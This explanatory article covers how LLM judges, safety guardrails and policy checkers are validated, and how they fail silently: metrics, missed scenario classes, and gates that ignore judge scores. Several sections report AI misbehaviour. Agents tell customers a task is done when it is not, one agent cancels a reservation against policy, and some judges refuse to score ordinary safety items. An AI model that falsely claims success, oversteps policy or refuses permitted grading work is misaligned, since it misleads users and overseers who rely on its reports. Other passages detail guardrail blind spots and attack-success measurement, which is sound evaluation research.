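# Validating LLM-based judges and policy checkers: silent failures, test coverage and regression

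## What is a model-based judge, and when does it fail silently?

A model-based judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that gives a verdict on the output of another system. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Language models mostly produce free text, and two good answers to the same question may share few words. Software that compares strings therefore grades them badly, while people who could grade them well are slow and expensive. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) attributes the spread of judges to these limits of string comparison and human grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 healthcare studies that used a judge, 7 of them from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Nobody reads most of the outputs that a judge grades,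 so its errors pass straight into scores and decisions.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives the material to grade, instructions, and usually either a rubric (a list of criteria, with a description of what meets each one) or the text of a policy. It returns a label such as pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two answers, often with written reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a pointwise grader that returns a number within a set range; a threshold then converts the number to a pass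 or fail.

Many judges now grade agents, which are language models that act through software tools, for example by looking up an order or issuing a refund. These judges grade a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent has finished. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A judge that receives only the messages cannot tell this from a real booking.

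### Where developers use judges

Judges score models' answers on benchmarks, the sets of test tasks developers use to compare models. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluations, often graded by an LLM, as increasingly central to measuring what AI systems can do. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution. Its marks add up to a total that converts to the German law school grading scale.

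Model-based judges also monitor systems in use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that checks the output of the company's image generator and its video model, Sora 2, and blocks unsafe material in real time. In some launches, this kind of checking took up to 16% of total computing power.

Model-based judges also help decide whether a release goes out. Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations on every agent change and model upgrade before the new version reaches users. When a release depends on a judge's verdicts, any failure the judge misses reaches users, and a false alarm holds back a sound version.

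### Judges of quality and policy checkers

A judge of quality grades how good an output is. A policy checker decides whether an output or action breaks a written rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are policy checkers that take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A developer can therefore change the rules by editing the policy text, whereas an older safety classifier learns from labelled examples and never receives the policy. *CompliBench* (2026) sets a more detailed task, drawn from contact centres. The judge receives a dialogue and a guideline document, and must identify which guideline applies to each of the agent's turns and whether the turn violates it. A policy checker can also be an ordinary program without a language model.

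A high-quality output can still violate policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent that cancels a reservation at a customer's request, even though the airline's policy doesn't allow it. The conversation ends politely, and an LLM judge passes the episode.

### Counting a judge's errors

To measure a judge's errors, you need reference labels to check its verdicts against. Suppose people label 1,000 transcripts and find a policy violation in 100 of them. A judge then reviews the same 1,000 transcripts and flags 106.

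| | Violation | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 88 | 18 | 106 |
| Judge passes | 12 | 882 | 894 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A flag is a verdict that something is wrong, and it counts as the "positive" result. The 12 violations that the judge passed are missed failures, or false negatives. The 18 sound transcripts that it flagged are false alarms, or false positives. Four measures follow directly from the counts:

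- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the judge flags: 88 / 100, or 88%.
- Specificity is the share of sound transcripts that the judge passes: 882 / 900, or 98%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 88 / 106, or 83%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference label: (88 + 882) / 1,000, or 97%. When the reference labels come from people, this is also the raw agreement between judge and people.

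Accuracy depends heavily on how common violations are. A program that passed every transcript would score 90% here and catch no violations. In real data, Im found that always answering "compliant" on the question of policy compliance would match the human labels in 68.8% of episodes, and none of the four automatic evaluators in the main comparison did better.

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It corrects raw agreement for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of flagging but handed out the flags at random:

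kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the judge flags 10.6% of the transcripts and people flag 10%. Chance agreement is 0.106 × 0.10 for the flags plus 0.894 × 0.90 for the passes, or 0.815. Observed agreement is 0.970, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or about 0.84. The program that passes everything gets a kappa of zero.

The correction lowers the score most when one label dominates. For that reason, a study cited by Li and colleagues had raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a judge to sort 50 errors into three types, none of which held more than half of the errors. Agreement was slightly lower, at 78%, but kappa was higher, at 0.63. Many validations, including *BLUEX v2* (2026), use the Landis and Koch scale, which rates a kappa from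 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything above that as "almost perfect", the rating the judge in the example would receive.

None of these figures is enough on its own to describe a judge's performance. *PROBE* (2026), a study of policy compliance in agents that use tools, compared its judge with a human consensus on 207 policy instances. The judge missed only 4 of 42 violations, a recall of 90%, which is slightly better than the judge in the example. But it also raised 121 false alarms, so its precision was only 24%, and the same counts give an accuracy of about 40%.

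### A failure that the totals hide

The table groups all 100 violations together. Suppose 10 of them belong to one scenario class, a group of cases that share a feature relevant to the verdict. In these ten, for example, the agent changed an account without confirming the customer's identity. The judge flags 88 of the other 90 violations but none of these ten, so its recall is 98% outside the class and zero inside it.

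The table does not show this. A judge that flagged 79 of the 90 and 9 of the 10, with the same 18 false alarms, would produce an identical table, and therefore the same accuracy, recall, precision and kappa. Accuracy would also have barely changed if the first judge had caught all ten, rising from 97% to 98%. Even a correction of the reported violation rate for the judge's errors would normally use the overall recall of 88%, so it would not reveal the missed class either.

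This is a silent failure, meaning a concentration of wrong or missing verdicts in one scenario class that no error message, alarm or overall score reveals. Any grader makes some errors like the two misses among the other 90 violations, but the ten misses mean that the judge lets through every violation of one kind. False alarms can also be concentrated, for instance if a judge flags most sound transcripts in one language.

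Some published results break overall agreement down by criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used the majority vote of three LLMs to judge chatbot responses to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa between that vote and the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but it ranged from 0.97 for failing to refer the user to help to 0.34 for embellishing what the user had said. Low agreement on one criterion is a less serious fault than zero recall, but a reader who saw only the overall kappa could not have known about it.

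A loud failure stops the process or leaves an error behind, as when the judge's server times out or the software cannot read the verdict. Engineers handle such cases routinely. *BenGER* requires verdicts in a fixed format, retries those that do not conform, and reports an evaluation failure if they remain unreadable. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark in which five LLM judges grade every response, also prescribes the exact structure of the verdict and retries each call up to three times. These measures catch unreadable verdicts but miss a wrong "pass" in the correct format. Software can also turn a loud failure into a silent one by counting an unreadable verdict as a pass or dropping the case from the average. Gates that respond only to loud events miss silent failures too. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) found that the gate on a food-ordering agent failed a conversation only if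 the agent hung or broke a hard-coded check.

### Agreement is not recall

Published validations usually report a judge's agreement with people because they are meant to test whether the judge can stand in for a human grader, and one modest labelled sample is enough to measure that as a single number. Agreement is averaged over all cases, so when most outputs are sound, it mostly reflects how the judge handles sound outputs and doesn't show what the judge misses.

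Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers almost always report a judge's reliability as agreement, not as recall of real defects. This slightly overstates the case in healthcare, where Li and colleagues found some studies that report recall or sensitivity, but the measures they judged common enough to compare across studies were agreement rate, kappa and correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) ranked 54 judges by correlation and kappa alone, and its benchmark for human-level judging was the average kappa between human annotators, 0.801. The judge in the worked example has a kappa above that benchmark despite its hole.

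*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) contains a typical validation. People and the judge marked the same 50 answers right or wrong and agreed on 48, which gives 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.83. This is reasonable evidence for the aggregate comparisons the paper uses the judge for, but such a small check was unlikely to expose a rare failure. A random sample of 50 transcripts from the 1,000 in the example would have about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten violations that the judge misses.

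*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) measured both agreement and recall on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be acceptable English and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs, and for 19 pairs at most half of them chose the sentence that BLiMP marks as acceptable. Three LLMs then judged the same pairs. They agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). Yet they flagged only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people did not support, while one person working alone flagged 47%. As in the worked example, people supported roughly 95% of the labels, so an LLM that nearly always sides with the benchmark will agree with people on nearly every pair but detect almost none of the unsupported labels.

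Nineteen pairs is a small sample, and the gap was much narrower on a Quebec French benchmark with 112 unsupported labels, where the LLMs caught 38% to 46% and one person caught 50%. The results also changed with the prompt. When the LLMs rated each English sentence separately, they caught 38% to 52% of the unsupported labels, but at least four in five of their flags were wrong.

High consistency, like high agreement, can hide a judge's failures. Im had a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, judge 2,160 customer-service episodes twice each, and the two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. Human annotators labelled 120 of the episodes and confirmed 11 in which the agent changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, as in the cancelled reservation. The judge passed all 11, and did so again when the policy document was added to its prompt. When given the uncut transcript, it passed 10 without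 the policy and all 11 with it. Eleven cases are too few to estimate recall precisely, but the judge's recall on this class of scenario is close to zero.

A stronger model, gpt-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy. With the policy it flagged all 11, but also 40 of the 55 episodes that annotators had found entirely correct, so it gained recall but lost specificity. A simple program that compared only whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred also flagged all 11, but only 2 of the 55 correct episodes. The comparison is not quite even, because the program used the benchmark's own annotation of which tasks called for a change, which the judges did not have. The program also missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which annotators found the agent's decision about changing data wrong. In 25 of those 29, the agent made a change that the task called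 for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

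## How does a judge miss one kind of failure and still look accurate?

A judge that rarely rejects anything looks accurate when failures are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this on feedback that language models wrote for 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Fourteen LLMs judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and people labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly these two rates would be right 91% of the time.

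A judge that misses more invalid feedback can even have higher accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of the fourteen judges, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy works out at about 82%, well below that of a judge with half its recall. Combining the judges helped little because they tended to miss the same cases. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all fourteen judges, and a majority vote caught only 19.2%. A rule that rejected feedback whenever four judges did caught 30.9%.

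*PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that would shift power, contains an extreme case. A majority of its five annotators judged 6 of 60 responses harmful, and the judge marked none. The judge therefore agreed with the majority on 90% of responses, but its recall and kappa were both zero. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.42), so some of the six may be debatable, but they had read the same material as the judge.

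These rates do not explain why a judge misses one particular kind of fault. A fault stops a release only if the evidence reaches the judge, the judge recognises and records the fault, and the gate acts on the record. Researchers have found cases where each of these steps failed, and others where the judge gave no verdict.

### Evidence outside the judge's input

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge has no access to files, database records, the state of a screen or the results of running code unless someone includes them in its prompt. In one test in *trajectory-judge* (2026), the judge received only the customer's goal and the agent's final answer, so it could not detect faults in the steps between them.

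Evidence can also be lost while software prepares the judge's input. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, turns each screenshot into a written list of evidence and then decides from the list. It agrees with people on about 90% of runs. But when an agent had to choose a family-friendly recreation area from its photos, two of the three judge models listed only the text in the screenshots. They then treated the agent's claims about the photos as hallucinations, although the agent had seen the photos. Such a judge could be wrong on every task that depends on pictures and still agree with people on most other tasks.

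Whether extra context helps a judge depends on the kind of context. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the source material from which an output was generated, rather than the output alone, raised recall by 32 percentage points. A reference on its own did not help. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 without it, where guessing gives 0.5. When the source material was arranged as claims and evidence, a small model that only checks whether a statement follows from a text had a recall of 0.927, compared with 0.915 for the language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms.

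### A judge and a gate in one product

Zhang and colleagues followed faults through the later stages in their study of a food-ordering agent, which serves a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms. A program generated the test conversations, which the paper calls rounds. Each round combined one of 34 scenario families, such as a large group order or a cancellation, with a language, a customer type and a length of five to nine customer turns.

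The built-in judge gave each round a pass or fail for intent, for brand voice and for personalisation. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate decided whether the round passed. For comparison, an analyst read the full conversations and tool calls, and recorded a "pattern" only when a faulty behaviour recurred.

In the first batch of 31 rounds, human review found nine patterns, of which the automated system had captured two, or 22%. The researchers then extended the batch to 100 rounds, in which people confirmed 23 separate defects. The gate failed none of these rounds, so although the paper credits it with the two captured patterns, they more likely came from a log to which the system copies the judge's low scores.

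Many of the faults involved how one turn related to another. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To assess the agent's reply, a judge has to compare the allergy with items the customer added earlier. In another, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then says to confirm the order. The confirmation refers to a proposal from three turns before, and an agent that has lost track of it can still write a polite and plausible reply.

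Zhang and colleagues rated the judge's chance of catching each kind of fault. They rated it "medium" for invented statistics and replies in the wrong language, which are visible in a single turn. They rated it "low" for items the agent only imagined adding to the cart, and close to none for a lost proposal. These are the researchers' ratings of examples, not measured detection rates.

The rubric was also an obstacle, because it gave the judge no category for half of the 30 patterns that human review confirmed across all batches.

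| Kind of fault | Patterns | Category in the judge's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the cart, quantities and earlier proposals | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Guardrails, such as asking for confirmation | 3 | None |
| Recovery after a problem | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergies | 2 | None |

The judge's written notes show where it put faults that had no category of their own. It wrote a suspected-bug note for 125 rounds in a set of 220. A keyword search classed 114 of these notes as describing a fault in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge had scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Anyone who sorted the faults by category would have sent these ordering problems to the people responsible for the agent's tone.

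None of the 125 notes led to a failed round, because the gate depended only on breakdowns and hard-coded checks and did not use the judge's scores or notes. An earlier set of 381 rounds confirms this. The gate failed 121 of them, all because the agent had not responded, and passed all 144 in which the agent had responded and the judge had written a note.

### Faults the judge does not see and faults it does not record

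A faulty release can pass because the judge did not detect the fault, or because the judge detected it but had no way to report it to the gate. In the first case, the judge may need more evidence or a stronger model, while in the second it may be enough to add a new category and have the gate check it.

The gate ignored every category, so its result of zero out of 23 is no evidence of what the judge noticed. A perfect judge attached to the same gate would also have produced a zero. The missing categories did not cause that result, but they would matter once someone connected the scores to the gate.

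Zhang and colleagues conclude from the judge's notes that it often sees the faults. That is plausible, but they did not check the notes against human labels. The judge suspected a bug in 57% of rounds. When two annotators read a sample of 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output, one marked defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge and the annotators may not have read the same rounds, and both annotators missed some real defects. Even so, the gap suggests that many of the notes were false alarms. If so, a gate that acted on every note would block many sound conversations.

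The paper is also unclear about how much of the conversation the judge saw, describing it as scoring the transcript in one place and only the last turn in another. The researchers propose adding the missing categories, letting them trigger the gate, and showing the judge how the cart and the open proposal change from turn to turn, but they have not yet tested any of this. They expect new categories alone to fix the labels but to catch few of the faults that span several turns.

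The study covers one agent for one brand, and its counts are small. The 95% confidence interval for two out of nine runs from 6% to 55%, and for zero out of 23 it reaches 14%. The program that generated the conversations favoured complicated orders and cancellations, where faults across turns are common, so the system would probably catch a larger share in ordinary traffic. The human reference is also imperfect, because the 23 defects rest on one analyst's judgement, and in the blind sample seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed. Such omissions make the true number of defects higher than the count. These limits don't affect the finding that the gate did not read the scores, which comes from the software and its logs. Because the gate did not read them, there are no flags to which the standard correction for a judge's errors could be applied.

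### Confident wording

A judge can have the evidence it needs and still base its verdict on something else. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent tells the customer it has completed a task but the database shows it has not. The study used 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a simulated company's database. Agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. They failed 1,730 times, and Advani classed 616 of these failures as false successes. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system.

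Advani then asked five LLM judges whether the agent had completed the task, across 295 conversations. Each judge answered yes or no and gave its confidence, which together yield a score for how suspicious the conversation looked. Advani scored the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

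The highest score any judge reached under any prompt was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the whole conversation, the same model scored 0.576. A checklist did not improve that score, but a prompt containing the full task specification, including the actions the agent was supposed to take, raised it to 0.632. Missing evidence is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors. All five judge models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

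Advani attributes the errors to confident closing language, such as a statement that a refund "has been processed". The judges gave conversations with such language a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower than conversations in which the agent admitted that it could not finish. Both groups had failed, so a judge that went by the outcome would have scored them alike. The groups differed in more than wording, however, so a cleaner test used conversations in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote only the closing message in a confident style. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Wording alone can mislead a judge, but it does not explain all the errors, because the judges still performed poorly when they could not see the closing message.

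An explanation can sway a judge even when it isn't written to deceive. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation given with the answer. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

Simple text classifiers did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained them on labelled conversations, using little more than counts of words and word pairs, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data. The conversation before the closing messages evidently carries a signal, because a classifier trained without those messages did almost as well as one trained with them (0.924 against 0.934 on an easier split of the data). This comparison matters because Advani identified false successes by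 searching the closing messages of failed conversations for phrases such as "successfully", and a classifier could have learned only that rule.

Two of the paper's other comparisons make the judges look worse than the data justify. In the first, a classifier that flags 10% of conversations catches 72% of false successes, while the best judge catches 13%. The reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the conversations in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of conversations can catch only 22% of false successes. The AUROC gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is the better guide because AUROC does not depend on how common the failures are.

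The second comparison uses AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. The best judge scored 0.54 and a classifier scored 0.95. The test set contained false successes and admitted failures but no real successes. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would have scored about 0.5, so the result is not evidence that the judges failed.

The classifiers also have a weakness, because they learn the vocabulary of one business and never check the database. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower. The simplest classifier recovered to 0.79 with 50 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, and to 0.83 with 100. A more complex one got worse with more examples. A team that moved such a classifier to a new product without fresh labels would get normal-looking scores and no warning that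 the scores had become much less reliable.

### Verdicts that do not follow the rubric

Even when a rubric has the right categories, the overall verdict may not depend on them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Judges compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a formula to predict the overall verdict from the five scores and measured how much of the variation in verdicts it left unexplained. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning.

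When a large share of the variation in verdicts is unexplained, a reader cannot infer from the rubric what the verdict measures. Conciseness, for example, had its own category and distinct scores but had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts. The unexplained share does not prove that the verdicts were wrong. The judge was instructed to reconsider the weight of each criterion for every task, and a single formula cannot account for changing weights, so part of the unexplained variation may come from following that instruction.

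The scores for most of the other criteria were strongly correlated, often above 0.93. This makes breaking a judge's results down by criterion a less reliable way to find silent failures. If a judge gives a favored answer high marks on every criterion, the safety score may not reflect a safety fault in that answer. The final ranking makes the problem even harder to see. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks players by their wins and losses, and after the conversion the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation.

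### Missing verdicts

Dropping the cases that a judge declines can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose the judge in the earlier example had declined to judge the ten identity-check violations instead of passing them, and the software had left those cases out of the score. The judge's reported recall would have risen from 88% to 98%, because only the other 90 violations would have counted.

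Judges do decline some kinds of requests more than others. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks to see whether rewording an instruction changes the verdict. In one task, the judge had to pick the more relevant of two passages from a collection of medical papers about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every one. None of the three declined anything in the other three tasks. The refusals are therefore "not missing at random", in the paper's words, and cases on sensitive subjects are the most likely to be missing.

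Counting refusals as unreadable answers would also have hidden why some verdicts were missing. Of the 1,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the medical task, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 an answer that the software could not read. Combining the last two groups would have put the rate of formatting problems at 41.7% of all calls. The actual rate was 22.4% of the 751 calls that the judge did not refuse.

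Leaving out the refusals can also bias the estimate of consistency, because rewording an instruction can change whether the judge answers at all. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore calculated bounds by counting every pair of requests with a refusal first as a disagreement between the two wordings, then as an agreement. The judge's consistency could lie anywhere between 0.486 and 0.746. The refusals did not explain why the three Claude models differed in consistency here, since the estimates barely changed when the researchers kept only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered. That check measures only consistency, so it cannot show whether the judge would have been right on the items it declined.

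A default value can distort results as much as a dropped case. In the study by Feuer and colleagues, the software recorded a tie ("no preference") whenever it could not extract a score. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, this happened in 0.12% of cases for correctness but in 33% for safety, often because the judge had written that safety did not apply. Jain and colleagues found that 9.7% of their judges' verdicts were missing, mostly because the judges had not reproduced the feedback or the label in the required form. With these verdicts missing, a majority vote of the fourteen judges misestimated a model's share of valid feedback by up to 14.8 percentage points. After the researchers repaired most of the gaps, the largest error was 4.8 points.

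Missing scores distort averages most in small categories. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, used Claude to score a benchmark with six safety questions. Claude refused to score two of them regardless of the tested model's answers, so every safety average covered only four questions, and the original results did not show this. The developers changed the results table to show the number of scored items beside each average and a separate count of the judge's refusals for each model.

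## Where do safety judges and policy checkers go wrong?

Safety judges, which decide whether a text is harmful, have very different error rates for different kinds of harm. Their accuracy also varies with the style of the text and the model that wrote it. Policy checkers have further difficulties because some rules depend on facts missing from the transcript and others have exceptions to their exceptions.

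### Differences between kinds of harm

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails, safety judges that companies run alongside a chatbot to block harmful text. The researchers collected more than 150 policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models then wrote examples that broke a given rule, along with safe examples on the same topic.

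The results are mostly F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Half the test examples are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, only a little below the hate speech average. A single guardrail with an F1 of 0.273 on such a set must have missed at least two thirds of the violations.

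Recall also varied widely between domains, as these five guardrails show:

| Guardrail | Social media messages | EU data protection law | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 82% | 88% | 86% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 90% | 77% | 50% | 86% |
| LLM Guard (GPT-4o) | 78% | 74% | 76% | 33% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 3% | 61% | 29% | 76% |
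| Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |

Llama Guard 4 misses nearly every breach of data protection law, but anyone who tested it only on cybersecurity would think it a reasonable choice. Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of those breaches, and the larger version of Llama Guard 3 caught 25%. A team that followed only the average F1 on Instagram's rules would have seen an improvement, from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4.

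Some of these guardrails were probably never meant to cover data protection or finance. If so, a low figure reflects the product's scope more than its accuracy, but a company that relies on it to enforce those rules is still unprotected. The labels are also less certain than human ones because they are based on the instructions given to the model that wrote the examples, so some apparent misses may be examples that do not break the rule.

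In the social media domain, average precision was 0.701 and average recall 0.479. Kang and colleagues call this a "conservative bias", meaning that the guardrails avoid false alarms but miss violations as a result. Precision would be much lower on ordinary traffic, where violations are much rarer than in the test set. On a balanced set, these averages correspond to flagging roughly 20% of compliant posts. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 posts broke a rule, a guardrail would flag about 48 of them along with nearly 2,000 compliant posts, and its precision would be about 2%.

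### Style

Changing the style of a response can change a safety judge's verdict even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled responses, half of them unsafe, as a list, a formal news report and a story. New human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels at least 99% of the time.

Presenting responses as stories affected the four judges in the study, while presenting them as lists made little difference. The judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, missed 6 of the 50 unsafe responses in their original form and 18 in story form, a rise of 0.24 in its missed-failure rate. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer unsafe responses in story form, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 9.

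WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because a drop in false alarms, from 6 to 3, partly offset a rise in misses. Fifty unsafe responses are too few to measure these changes precisely. But every story has an original with the same content, so harder requests cannot explain the rise in misses.

### Outputs from adversarial prompting

Researchers often use safety judges to measure how well a model withstands adversarial prompts, which try to make it produce material it should refuse. The reported attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge flags an output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges are accurate enough for this. The study used a random sample of 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests and collected outputs from four open models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, under five prompting methods.

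A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge first scored the outputs, and people labelled only outputs it had flagged. They saw the original request and the output, and rated the output from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 and above, which include partial compliance, counted as harmful. Because the scale measures compliance, an output could count as harmful even if its content was wrong or useless.

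The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves. Workers hired through a labelling company labelled another 4,272 after passing a quiz of ten examples. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they found 95% agreement on whether the output was harmful.

The preprint contains two numerical errors. The two groups of labels add up to 6,642, as the abstract states, but the list of contributions gives 6,442. The preprint also swaps the percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the set and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The first judge flagged every output in the set, so its precision on this set was only 22%, not the 78% that the printed figures imply.

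The researchers then compared the human labels with those from four other judges: Aegis Guard, HarmBench's judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison, they chose 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and prompting method, so guessing would score 50%.

The accuracy of HarmBench's judge depended on which model wrote the text. With one prompting method, it correctly judged 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. On average, outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

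JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs also varied with the prompting method, from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. AUROC does not depend on the flagging threshold, so moving the threshold would not have solved the problem.

Accuracy also varied by topic, and even more between individual requests. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. They also shared many errors across the whole set. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that the other three got wrong.

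The judges' average accuracy over all 100 requests was either 53% or 57% (the preprint gives both). When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which judges did best, accuracy rose to 70%, and they released these requests as a more reliable benchmark. Part of the increase comes from selecting requests by the judges' accuracy. A model tested only on this benchmark could also be unsafe on the 59 excluded requests without anyone noticing.

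### What the flagged outputs cannot show

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cannot estimate how many harmful outputs the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it passed. The researchers argue that nearly all of these were refusals or irrelevant text and that labelling them would have used up the budget. This is plausible, since some methods make up to 10,000 attempts per request, but the researchers did not check even a small random sample.

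This gap affects the study's corrected success rates. A request usually counts as a success if the judge flags any of its outputs, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers therefore multiplied each reported rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the prompting method with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction removes false alarms but cannot add harmful outputs that the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher than the corrected ones.

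The preprint's claim that judges are barely better than a coin flip is also limited to an unusually hard labelled set, in which every harmless output had already misled one judge. Suppose a test produces 10,000 outputs and the first judge flags 1,000 of them. A second judge that is right on 57% of the flagged outputs and 98% of the rest would be right on about 94% overall. The near-random accuracy in this study is therefore compatible with the high agreement that developers of these judges report.

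The differences between models and prompting methods are more reliable because the same filter applied to all of them, although it may have selected harder cases from some models than from others. Part of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The judges were developed with their own definitions, and a judge that checks for usable dangerous content will differ from labellers who rate willingness to comply. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

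### Facts outside the transcript

A policy checker can miss a violation because the transcript doesn't contain the fact needed to detect it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with ordinary names, but one contains pay guidance that only the personnel department and managers may see. The personnel department had put it there temporarily. Neither the request nor the file list reveals the restriction, so the assistant appears to be helpfully following instructions.

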